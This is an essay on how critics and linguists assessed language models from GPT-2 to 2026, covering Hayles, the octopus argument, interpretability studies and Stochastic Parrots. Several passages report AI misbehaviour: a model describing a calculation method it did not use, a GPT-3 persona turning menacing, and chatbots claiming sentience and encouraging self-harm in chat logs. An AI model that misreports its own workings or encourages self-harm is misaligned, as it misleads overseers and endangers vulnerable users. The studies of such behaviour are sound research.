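GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion parameters. It could imitate a style from a prompt alone, whereas GPT-2 had usually needed further training. In the fall of 2019, students at Kenyon College gave GPT-2 the opening lines of a scene from *Sex and the City*, filmed the best three results and showed them to their class along with the real scene. The class easily told the real scene from the generated ones. The students then trained the model further on every episode of the series, which improved the style, but the scenes were still not coherent.

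Katherine Elkins and Jon Chun, who taught at Kenyon, published their own test of GPT-3 as a writer in September 2020. Hayles (2022) reports in *Inside the Mind of an AI* that they had an instructor grade two samples of its writing as if an undergraduate had written them, and that the samples received an A and an A-minus, with warm comments. Elkins and Chun found that GPT-3 could fail at the simplest linguistic tasks yet excel at harder ones, such as imitating an author or writing philosophically.

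That unevenness was worth noticing. A teacher can normally infer from an A that, for example, a student has done the reading and could discuss it in class. A machine that writes the same essay may be unable to do things any such student could. Elkins and Chun's finding is therefore a reason not to rely on a model for easy work just because it does hard work well. The grades are weaker evidence. They show that GPT-3 could produce an essay worth an A, but two essays are too few to show how often it did.

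In July 2020, an amateur ran a neater experiment in *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post about writing fiction with the model. The blogger kept the title and invented author of a science fiction story fixed and changed only the line that introduced it. One version introduced it as "an award winning short story" and another as a short story from fanfiction.net, a site for amateur writers. The first led to sentences such as one about people who watched a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". The second led to plainer prose with more spelling and grammar mistakes. The blogger had ranked the introductions beforehand, and the results matched that ranking.

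The blogger judged quality subjectively and knew which story was which, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Its direction is what one would expect of a base model, and it means a poor answer is weak evidence that a model can't do better. Someone who tests for a dangerous ability with a careless prompt may conclude that the model lacks it.

### Hayles reads GPT-3

N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who had long written about the relation of humans to computers, asked whether critics should care that a machine had written a text. She used the term *null strategy* for the view that they shouldn't. She conceded that Barthes and Foucault seemed to support this view, and wrote that critics had, "as if in a fever dream", been preparing for text-generating machines half a century early.

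This is about as strong a claim of priority as any humanist made in those years, but Hayles immediately limited it. She thought it had always been an exaggeration to say that a system of language, rather than a person, produces a text. If Shakespeare, Marlowe and Webster had been variations of GPT-3, critics could treat them as interchangeable, which no Renaissance specialist would accept. In her view, though, a system alone did produce GPT-3's texts. On this account the theory was wrong about human writers, and its accuracy about GPT-3, a machine its proponents had never seen, is better described as luck than as foresight.

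Hayles thought it mattered who wrote a text, and her reasoning began with how children learn words. A child hears the word "cup" while someone she knows lifts a cup to her mouth, so she associates the word with a taste, a movement and a person. GPT-3 had only other words to learn from. Hayles inferred that its grasp of what words refer to must be weak, and called this weakness *fragility of reference*. She expected it to appear in any machine text sooner or later, usually within a couple of paragraphs. Elkins and Chun had compared GPT-3's learning through repeated exposure to a child's, and Hayles rejected that comparison.

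One of Hayles's examples is a GPT-3 reply that denied being conscious, described its author as a cold, calculating machine and added that it was responding only "to defend my honor". Another comes from *Pharmako-AI*, a book that K. Allado-McDowell presented as co-written with GPT-3. When Allado-McDowell mentioned living among trees, GPT-3 generated the reply that it too saw "a lot of foxes, raccoons and deer" and loved them. Hayles objected to readers who took such lines for feeling or insight, since the program had never seen a raccoon. She treated this confident false report as a problem of interpretation, but it becomes a practical problem when a model writes just as fluently in the first person about a symptom or a court case.

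Hayles's evidence for fragility has gaps. She could not obtain the prompt behind the line about honor, and she admitted that the prompt might have caused it. If someone had just insulted the machine, the remark would be a sensible continuation. She also doubted that the *Pharmako-AI* passages were direct transcripts, partly because they showed none of the fragility she found elsewhere. This reasoning makes her claim hard to refute, because it treats a text without lapses as a sign of human interference. Fragility is also no longer a good way to recognize machine writing, since the models of 2026 can write far more than a couple of paragraphs without such a slip.

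Hayles did not conclude that GPT-3's texts were meaningless, and proposed that critics work out a language model's *Umwelt* from its design and training texts. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll had used the word for the world as a given animal's senses present it. Hayles read four exchanges with GPT-3 in this way. Most came from the website of Gwern Branwen, a blogger who had been testing the model since June 2020, so she was mostly choosing from material Branwen had already selected.

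Two other writers, Ethan Plaue and William Morgan, wanted to know whether GPT-3 could reflect on the biases of its sources. They wrote a prompt in the machine's voice: "As an AI, what am I hiding? What must I keep silent?" GPT-3 continued with a speaker who knows everyone's thoughts, lies and fears, but who then admits to "more holes than patches", and the passage ends with a God who remains unknowable. In Hayles's reading, the speaker begins as an all-knowing program facing pitiful humans, becomes a program with gaps in its knowledge, and finishes on the humans' side against God. She connected the all-knowing program to the many texts on the web that worry about surveillance, and noted that GPT-3 often reversed roles in this way when a prompt sounded antagonistic.

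A safety researcher would notice that a suspicious question brought out a menacing AI, that the speaker changed character within a single reply, and that it made absurd claims with complete confidence. Hayles saw complexity of style and "considerable creativity". She explained the speaker as a product of the prompt and of what people have written about AI, which is close to what janus later concluded from their own experiments with GPT-3. But she described the program itself as hesitating, doubting and deciding. Critics since Wimsatt and Beardsley had known to attribute a poem's thoughts to its speaker before its author. By applying that rule, she could have separated the model from the character it was producing.

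Hayles was more careful with a parody of AI skeptics in which GPT-3 repeatedly wrote of "mere, unenlightened humans". She suggested that the model had picked up the sarcastic tone from postcolonial writing. She rejected reading it as the sarcasm of an oppressed speaker forced to praise its masters, because GPT-3 had no self to resist with. GPT-3 may also simply have repeated itself, since a phrase that has occurred once in a text often becomes more likely to occur again. One passage isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

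No one else could check the passage either. Raley had pointed out to Hayles that GPT-3 answers the same prompt differently each time, so a reader has to trust whoever quotes it. OpenAI partly caused this problem by keeping GPT-3 on its own computers and giving outsiders access only through an interface. GPT-2's code is published, so a user can fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws, and get the same text again.

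Hayles recognized that models reproduce bias, and she cited an estimate that GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day. She did not discuss how a model might affect the person talking to it. She knew about InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 with post-training, but wrote about GPT-3 because the texts available on the web came from it. Her conclusions therefore apply to a base model that OpenAI was already replacing with one that behaved differently.

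### The code around the model

Hua and Raley returned to GPT-2 and studied its code, whereas Hayles had studied the machine through its sentences. In 2020 they had doubted that reading code would reveal much about such a system, but they now found a way to make it useful. They separated *core* code, which defines the model and computes its predictions, from *ancillary* code, which takes in the user's words, passes them to the model and uses the result. Even programmers find the core file hard to read, but the ancillary files are short and readable, and anyone can replace them.

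AI Dungeon relies heavily on the replaceable code around its language model. This code cuts off unfinished sentences, puts the model's text into the second person, corrects the punctuation and keeps track of past events. The "revert" command, which feels like turning back time, works by subtracting from a counter. For *This Word Does Not Exist*, an artwork that generates entries for an imaginary dictionary, the programmer trained GPT-2 on Urban Dictionary, where users define slang. Markers in the training text separated each word from its part of speech, definition and example. Ordinary code then looked for the same markers in GPT-2's output and laid out the pieces as a dictionary page. One result was "cochiadiography", a noun for "art and literature relating to these matters".

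The filters were also ancillary code, and they worked poorly. AI Dungeon replaced the words on a list of 114 profanities with asterisks, unless the player switched the filter off, and the list omitted "goddamned". The dictionary had a blacklist of 5,763,399 words and phrases, which included the harmless phrases "and guards" and "more complex" but let through "bastardistic". Hua and Raley saw that OpenAI had left each developer to decide what was acceptable. They also worried about control of the running program. If a user sets the number of samples to zero, GPT-2's code goes on printing text until someone stops it or the computer runs out of memory or power. They wrote that people's dealings with machine learning systems "cannot and should not take this form".

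They used the dictionary to argue against the idea that language models are sentient, since it exposes GPT-2 as a function that returns four pieces of data. This doesn't follow, because a human lexicographer could fill in a form with the same four boxes, and we would learn nothing about her mind from it.

The distinction between core and ancillary code was more useful when they discussed ChatGPT. They thought the excitement in late 2022 might have been milder if people had seen ChatGPT as an application, and added that its process of input and output was no different from GPT-2's. The loop was indeed the same, but post-training had changed the parameters, so much of ChatGPT's behavior, including what it refused to do, now came from the core. The location matters a great deal for safety because a developer can quickly delete a filter in ancillary code, but to remove a behavior from the parameters,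 they have to retrain the model or find a prompt that gets around it.

### What a chosen sample can prove

All these critics worked from samples that someone had picked. One sample is enough to prove that a model can do a thing, and close readers were good at noticing things that no benchmark listed. The trouble starts with how often. Suppose a model shows some behavior in a share p of its answers. If a critic draws n answers independently, the chance of seeing it at least once is

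1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behavior occurs in 2% of a model's answers, a critic who draws 50 has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of seeing it. If she prints only the striking answer, her readers can't tell whether it was one in fifty or nearly all of them. Finding nothing isn't much more reliable, because 50 draws will miss a behavior with a rate of almost 6% about one time in twenty. A single critic would almost certainly miss a fault that occurs in one story out of 10,000, but a million amateur players with one story each would see it about a hundred times.

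Critics often drew broader conclusions than their samples supported. In November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, The Hedgehog Review printed two pieces by GPT-3, one of which warned that machines were slowly killing us all. The review praised the links between sentences, but treated the awkward shifts of tone in the second piece as evidence of the limits of the whole approach.

Köbis and Mossink, whose work on machine-written poetry the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarized, had already called for studies that compare results with and without a human in the loop. If people find poems picked by a human more convincing than poems taken at random, the difference comes from the selection. The same comparison, applied to Hayles or to OpenAI's unicorns, would show how much of the impression came from the person who chose the text.

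Later researchers have measured some of what the first readers judged by reading. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, compared human and machine texts of several kinds. The model adapted its style to the kind of text, as Elkins and Chun might have expected, but its style varied less than people's did and favored nouns over verbs. A reader could hardly notice the narrower range in one good imitation, because it appears only across many texts. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) also uses statistical measures, including how predictable the wording is, to examine imitations of particular literary and political authors.

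Close readers can help decide what to count when measuring a model's behavior. Hayles's essay remarked that GPT-3 turned the tables on antagonistic prompts, but did not test the observation. A simple experiment would have been to write a hostile and a neutral version of the same question, sample a few hundred responses to each, and count how often a threatening speaker appeared.

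## The argument that language models have form but no meaning, 2020 to 2026

Hayles thought GPT-3 had a weak grasp of what words refer to, because it had learned them only from other words. In July 2020, when few scholars had yet tried GPT-3, two computational linguists had published a stricter version of this argument. *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning at all, however much text it receives (Bender and Koller 2020). Eight months later, Emily Bender and her co-authors used the argument in the paper on stochastic parrots. The argument matters for safety because many people took it to show what language models would never be able to do.

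### The octopus on the cable

The argument depends on its definitions. For Bender and Koller, *form* is whatever one can observe of language, such as ink, pixels or movements of the mouth. *Meaning* is the relation between form and something outside language. A speaker has a *communicative intent*, such as getting someone to open a window, and chooses an expression that can convey it. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, the meaning relation M is a set of pairs

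M ⊆ E × I

in which each pair (e, i) joins an expression to an intent that it can convey. To *understand* an expression is to work back from e to i. Listeners do this partly from a word's conventional meaning, which is the same in every context, and partly by guessing what the speaker has in mind. Someone whom a photographer asks to "do a Napoleon" has to work out that he should slip a hand inside his coat.

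The argument then runs as follows:

1. Meaning links expressions to intents, and intents are about things outside language.
2. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it.
3. A language model's training data contains only expressions.
4. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to recover their link to intents.
5. A system trained only to predict text therefore cannot learn meaning.

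Most critics would attack the fourth step, and Bender and Koller defended it with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day he cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

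Small talk goes well, because any coherent reply will do. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks of it. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A is satisfied, because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Bender and Koller wrote that O would give himself away at this point, if A lived long enough to notice.

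The catapult example makes the same point as the story of Weizenbaum's secretary, that a reader can find meaning in words whose sender meant nothing by them. The bear example adds the prediction that a system without meaning will fail when someone needs real help.

Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on the bear example and, unlike most early readers of the model, printed the first five results without choosing among them. One advised the victim to "punch the bear, and then run faster to the store". In another trial, they made the adviser Crocodile Dundee, and the model recommended hugging the bear. They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They concluded that GPT-2 could not do the sum, and they argued that the same would be true of "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

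### Three claims under one name

In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (March 2021), Bender and colleagues argued that the coherence of machine text is "in the eye of the beholder". People who talk to each other share some common ground, know that they share it, and keep track of each other's beliefs. They use the same skills to build a partial picture of a stranger whose writing they read, and they do this with machine text too. Bender and colleagues wrote that machine text has no basis in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind, and that it could not have one because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

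The paper therefore defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

In a footnote, Bender and colleagues addressed the objection that developers can build a larger system around a model to steer it towards a topic or style, which might look like intent. They proposed asking whether the system, or the organization that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. By that test, intent depends partly on who answers for a text, as Foucault's author function does, and partly on how the machine works.

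Besides the harms that could arise when readers take such text for someone's words, Bender and colleagues warned of "misdirected research effort". Researchers were working hard to make models beat benchmarks of language understanding. If models did so by manipulating form, Bender and colleagues doubted that this brought general language understanding any closer. That effort could have gone into methods that capture meaning, or into datasets in more languages that were small enough to curate carefully.

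The parrot therefore stands for three claims: language models have no access to the things words refer to, they have no communicative intent, and the effort spent on making them larger is misdirected. One of these claims can be true without the others. A car's navigation system doesn't intend anything by "turn left", but it keeps track of real roads and was worth building.

### Language as an activity

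Many literary theories did without intent, and Goodlad argues in *Toward a Critical Theory of Active Language* that they left her colleagues badly prepared for chatbots. Saussure had set aside parole, or language in use, to study langue, the underlying system. In her account, Derrida started instead from the act of writing, in which a person wishes to say something meaningful and leaves a mark separated from that wish. But the literary deconstructionists of the 1980s treated finished texts as if they were langue, and their successors still have much to say about reading and little about writing. A critic trained this way can read a chatbot's essay as a text without having a theory of what is missing from it.

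Goodlad wants a theory of *active language*, centred on the *writing subject*, a person who puts what she intends to say on the page. Her example is Winston Smith in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, who sits down to begin a diary, a crime he could be executed for, and finds he has forgotten what he meant to say. A language model, by contrast, can always compute another token and risks nothing by doing so.

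She also rejects the idea that a model is langue made real. Langue is an abstraction of a whole language and makes sense only in contrast to parole. A model is closer to what Harris proposed, a record of which words occur near each other, though human workers have then heavily adjusted the model.

Goodlad describes well what a student gives up when a chatbot writes her essay. But her theory gives Bender's position less independent support than it seems to, because both rely on the psycholinguist Herbert Clark, who analyzed language as something speakers and listeners do together. Derrida is also awkward support for that position, because if a text always reaches its readers cut off from its writer's intention, readers may be able to do a good deal with a text that had no intention behind it. Active language is a theory of people, so it gives little help in predicting what a machine can produce.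 Ted Underwood, another literary scholar, had already replied to the parrot paper that such systems were worth studying as models of culture.

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, came to a similar view from enactive cognitive science, which studies the mind as the activity of a living body. They argue that engineers treat a language as a complete thing that data can capture, when it is a practice, or "languaging". Its participants need bodies, since gesture, tone and hesitation are part of what they do. They also need each other, because every utterance responds to someone or expects a response. Two strangers at a job interview, for example, are already cooperating before either has spoken. Finally, participants must have something at stake, which Birhane and McGann call *precariousness*. Living things must keep acting to maintain themselves, and people can be hurt or exploited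 through what they say. On this view, the simplest real language is more like play with a baby who can't yet talk than like a grammatical sentence.

Precariousness is the hardest of these conditions for a model to meet. A developer can connect a model to cameras or a robot, and an assistant does respond to its user, but it doesn't have a life that could go badly because of a clumsy reply. Birhane and McGann compare language models to aircraft, remarking that an Airbus teaches us nothing important about how hummingbirds fly. The comparison supports their claim that models and human speakers differ in kind, but it also suggests that a machine can get the result without the biology, since an Airbus does fly.

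A popular retort is that people are parrots too. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) quotes a 2022 tweet by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI: "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". She had answered this argument in a December 2024 interview for WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*. She said that people do reuse phrases they have heard, but they do so because the phrases are meaningful to them, and with communicative intent. She argued that ignoring this and equating models with people "devalue[s] what it means to be human". This is a good answer to Altman, but someone who accepts the difference and wants to know what a model can do needs another kind of evidence.

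### Texas between Dallas and Austin

Bender and Koller limited their argument more carefully than many people who repeat it. The argument applies only to systems trained purely to predict text. They allowed that a model might learn some meaning from photos paired with words, or from dialogues with a record of whether each exchange succeeded. Colleagues pointed out that public Java code contains unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that these tests could provide partial grounding if the developer equipped the model to recognize them.

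These concessions cover most of the assistants people now use. When people rank a model's answers during post-training, they record which utterances succeeded, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives the model feedback on whether it was right. The octopus argument as published therefore applies to base models and can't settle much about ChatGPT. Bender's encyclopedia article nevertheless describes the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as, at a fundamental level, "only manipulating linguistic form". It discusses human feedback as hidden labor, but not whether that feedback could also teach a model something about meaning.

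Whether a language model contains "any model of the world" depends on what happens inside it, which researchers have begun to study. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. A single artificial neuron usually has many unrelated functions, which makes its activity hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network that imitates the model's internal activity using 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For each prompt, the researchers traced how the active features affected one another and the output. Because the substitute is imperfect, they treated each trace as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model by suppressing or adding features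 and checking whether the output changed as expected.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The trace showed features for Texas active between Dallas and Austin, and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the model was not just repeating a string from its training data. In another test, the researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The languages shared groups of features, and 20 of the 27 features in those groups were active in all three. When the researchers swapped in features for "hot", taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.

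The results are hard to reconcile with a system that only joins up strings it has seen. The model contains facts in a form it can use, so changing one changes what follows from it. It's less clear that this amounts to reference. The model's Texas features are connected with Texas through people who had been there or read about it, and Bender and Koller held that internal representations of this sort reflect meaning without being meaning. Like their octopus, a model trained only on text couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of objects, whatever its features looked like.

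Their prediction about arithmetic was wrong. In 2020, OpenAI's own tests showed that GPT-3, a base model, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly when the prompt included a few examples. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added such numbers. For 36 + 59, one set of features put the sum near 92, another computed from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model was predicting the minute at which an observation ended. In a citation, the same feature helped to date volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* to 1995.

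This undermines an important step in the octopus argument. Bender and Koller had reasoned that O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to keep giving sensible replies without learning meaning. They left out the possibility that O could learn a general procedure from text and apply it to new cases.

The parrot is a better description of how the model explained its answer. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. People learn that method at school, but the model had not used it. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to explain its calculations by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to calculate by a different process.

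### A rhyme chosen in advance

A rhyming couplet in the same study provides a more direct test of whether the model puts words together "haphazardly," as the definition of the parrot says. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because the model produces one token at a time, it could have improvised until the last word and only then picked a rhyme, which is roughly how Anthropic's researchers had guessed it wrote.

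The trace instead showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended with "habit". When they suppressed the feature for words that rhyme with "it", the line ended with "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*. They also replaced both candidates with "green" at different points in the text, but this affected the last word only at the line break.

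The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like" in the middle of the line, which set up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a phrase that suited "habit". In a random sample of 25 other poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. For example, after "Boxes of books, a reader's delight," the model had first written a line ending in "might", but with "green" inserted it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green."

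Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed them in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. They got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Like Hayles's readings of GPT-3, the study shows that something can happen but not how often. But its interventions also show that the features caused the rhyme, which reading alone could not do.

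The model still generated one token at a time, but the computation behind a token can take account of a word that comes much later, so "haphazardly" is wrong, at least for these poems. Whether the model had an intent depends on the sense of the word. It set a target and chose words that led there, which is a modest part of what people mean by intending something. Bender and Koller define communicative intent as something the speaker wants to convey to another person. Someone who writes a couplet for her sister plans the rhyme and also wants her sister to laugh, and the experiment found evidence only of the planning.

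### New proofs and the charge of wasted effort

The charge of misdirected effort was partly a prediction, and by 2026 there was much more evidence to judge it by. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026), an August essay by a mathematician, begins by noting that language models are refuting old conjectures and solving long-open problems for a few thousand dollars.

Bender's encyclopedia article, published in June, offers a different explanation for claims that models reason. She writes that these claims extrapolate from scores on specific, finite benchmarks, and that the system outputs likely next words, which the people testing it interpret as reasoning. Evidence has supported this objection before. In 2020 Bender and Koller cited a study of BERT, an earlier Google language model, which had done surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. When researchers added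 examples that negated part of the originals, BERT's performance fell to chance.

It does not work against solutions to long-open problems, because nobody knew the answers and so nobody could have put them in a benchmark. A proof checker such as Lean can also test each step of a formal proof mechanically, without a generous reader to supply the missing meaning, as A did for the octopus. The ELIZA effect can make nonsense seem profound, but it does not affect whether a proof is valid.

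A defender of the octopus argument could reply that mathematics is the best possible subject for a system that has only form, because a formal proof is correct or incorrect by its form alone, whatever anyone intended by it. That is true, so the proofs are little evidence about whether models can refer to coconuts. But a defender who makes this reply also concedes that skill with form can take a system much further than the story of the bear suggested. These systems have had a good deal of training beyond predicting text, so they don't refute the claim about pure language models. They do show that research on large language models led to very capable machines.

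The complaint about alternatives is harder to settle, because no theorem can show what researchers would have achieved by putting more effort into curated data and neglected languages, as Bender and colleagues wanted. The field may also be no closer to their goal of understanding language as people do.

Bender's current objections also go beyond what the models can't do. Her article treats AI as a marketing term, an ideology and a way to hide and devalue people's labor. She still disputes the systems' reliability and asks for severe testing before anyone uses them. In an August 2026 post, Bender (2026) announced a newsletter about leaving the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for firm resistance to AI. Someone could hold that position and still accept every proof a model produces.

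### From "does not understand" to "cannot do"

In people, understanding and ability usually go together. A translator who doesn't understand Russian can't translate a Russian contract, so readers who hear that a machine doesn't understand language naturally conclude that it can't translate either.

Bender and Koller noticed that this inference might fail. Some programs were learning to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without being told which sentences matched. If these became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, that would seem to contradict the octopus argument. Bender and Koller suggested that one could instead conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That position is consistent, but the same reasoning applies to arithmetic, medical advice and advice about bears. The argument then becomes a claim about what understanding is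 and no longer predicts what a machine will fail to do. But Bender and Koller did predict failure for the bear and for three plus five, so readers had good reason to remember the octopus as a forecast.

The story reached many people who never saw the definitions. Elizabeth Weil retold it for a general audience in New York Magazine in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. Bender's press page, *Media*, lists a July 2025 interview with the Swiss broadcaster RTS whose headline calls AI, in French, a stochastic parrot with no faculty of reasoning, which is a stronger claim than that it lacks intent. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* announced a debate between Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI by asking whether chatbots really understand or are "just a mass of data and calculations" that simulates understanding. The question omits the possibility that a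 mass of calculations can solve problems its makers can't.

Some people who like the metaphor have since separated it from the forecast. *In defense of stochastic parrots* calls the phrase a nearly perfect description of how the models operate, and adds that stochastic parrots can be useful. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, also keep the metaphor, and write that the issue is not whether the models work but "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". Collas accepts that machines now produce proofs and argues that the real product of mathematics was always human understanding. In a close reading of the phrase "stochastic parrots" that October, the artist Eryk Salvaggio (2026) called the analogy "increasingly contested" and noted that Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell had both published updates on it that year.

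The difference between intent and ability matters when testing models for danger. An evaluator who believes that a model only recombines old phrases has little reason to check whether it can plan several steps ahead or find a security flaw that nobody has described. But a model does not need communicative intent to write a program that breaks into a computer. The same evaluator would be right to distrust the model's own account of how it wrote the program, given that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an inaccurate account of how it added numbers.

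## The risks "Stochastic Parrots" listed and the quarrel with AI safety, 2021 to 2026

The argument about meaning takes up only part of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", whose subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" Several of the harms that Bender and colleagues listed would remain even if the models understood every word. A model could still use too much electricity or reveal someone's home address.

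### Energy, data and leaks

Bender and colleagues began with the energy used to train language models. They cited an estimate that training one translation model had emitted 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, when an average person is responsible for about five a year. The estimate included an automated search through many possible designs, and Google researchers later recalculated it as far lower. By the same early estimates, a single training run of BERT took about as much energy as a flight across America. Bender and colleagues also raised the financial cost, since a gain of 0.1 points on the usual scale for translation quality could require $150,000 in computing, which few universities can afford.

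Bender and colleagues also asked who would bear the environmental harm. The Maldives may be under water by 2100, yet nobody was building large models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there. They wanted researchers to report their energy use and to judge models on efficiency as well as accuracy, and they repeated a proposal that governments fund shared computers. They added that running a model may eventually cost more than training it. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's users at more than 900 million a week, which makes this remark more important now than the 284 tons.

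Bender and colleagues explained why even a very large collection of web text doesn't represent everyone. Some people have no internet access, and others leave sites where they are harassed. On Twitter, some people who received death threats had their accounts suspended while the senders kept theirs. Engineers then choose which pages to collect. For GPT-2 they took pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of Reddit's American users were men. For GPT-3 they trained a filter to prefer web pages that resembled those collected for GPT-2. Another collection excluded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex. This removes pornography, but also pages where gay men use a word such as "twink" about themselves, an observation the paper credits to the researcher William Agnew.

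A model picks up whatever associations remain in its training data. BERT, for example, connected phrases about disabled people with negative words. The associations also stay fixed while society changes, which Bender and colleagues called *value-lock*. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors wrote and updated articles about earlier police shootings. A model trained before then would keep repeating the older accounts until someone paid to retrain it. Testing catches only some of these problems, because testers have to know in advance which groups to check. Some of the automatic toxicity scorers they used were also biased, and rated sentences as more toxic just for mentioning certain groups.

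"Stochastic Parrots" recommended setting aside money for documentation from the start and collecting no more text than that money could cover. Otherwise, it warned, developers would build up *documentation debt*, where datasets are undocumented and too big to document later. Training datasets instead grew from 570 gigabytes of text for GPT-3 to about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3. At three words to every four tokens, Llama 3's training text would take a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, more than 80,000 years to read, so any description of it has to rely on software and samples.

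Training can cause a language model to leak personal data. If a woman's address follows her name in the training text, the address becomes a likely continuation of the name. A model with enough parameters can fit even rare sequences closely, so someone who types the name may get the address back. Bender and colleagues cited an experiment in which larger models were more vulnerable to this than smaller ones. They rejected the excuse that the information was already public, since the model is another way to find it. Smaller, curated datasets would also help, because they would contain fewer addresses.

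### Text that nobody answers for

The remaining harms arise because readers assume that someone meant what they are reading. Two researchers had shown that GPT-3 could write as a conspiracy theorist. Bender and colleagues pointed out that extremists could easily fill a message board with such posts, making new recruits feel surrounded by people who agreed with them. They also described a 2017 case in which a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, translation software turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The police took the software's words for his, and such errors are harder to notice when the translation is fluent.

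In both cases, text enters a conversation without anyone being accountable for it. Bender and colleagues asked whether developers could watermark machine text so that others could detect it, and whether governments could regulate its use. They also recommended that developers hold a *pre-mortem*, an exercise in which a team imagines that its product has already failed and works backwards to the causes, and consult the people a product might hurt, before developers are too committed to change course. The paper's conclusion, published twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, calls work on synthetic human behavior "a bright line in ethical AI development". It warns that applications that believably imitate people risk extreme harms, which researchers need to understand beforehand.

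Gebru and her co-author Margaret Mitchell had co-led Google's Ethical AI team. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired Gebru nine days before the conference accepted the paper, after she refused to take her name off it. Google maintained she had resigned. It fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules. The published paper lists "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether" as its fourth author. In slides for a 2022 talk, Bender gave Mitchell's real name and credited three more contributors whom the author list omits. The authors had thus experienced firsthand the power companies have over research on their own products.

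### Chatbots as friends

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a May 2026 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of American adults who use the internet turned to AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. These purposes included amusement, which makes the figure less striking. A third of this group, or about 9% of adults online, considered the AI a friend.

The largest published figures on users in distress come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. Platformer calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, these shares come to 560,000 people in the first group and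 1.2 million in each of the others.

These numbers are uncertain because rare conditions are hard to count. In a made-up example, 500 of every million users show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag 450 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so the measured rate would be nearly three times the true one. Many of the people OpenAI counted would also have been ill or suicidal without ChatGPT, so the estimates show how many vulnerable people may be talking to a chatbot but not how many it harmed.

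In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the messages were sent to or by OpenAI's GPT-4o. All 19 people treated the chatbot as a person. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and were much more likely to do so soon after a user expressed romantic interest. Users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

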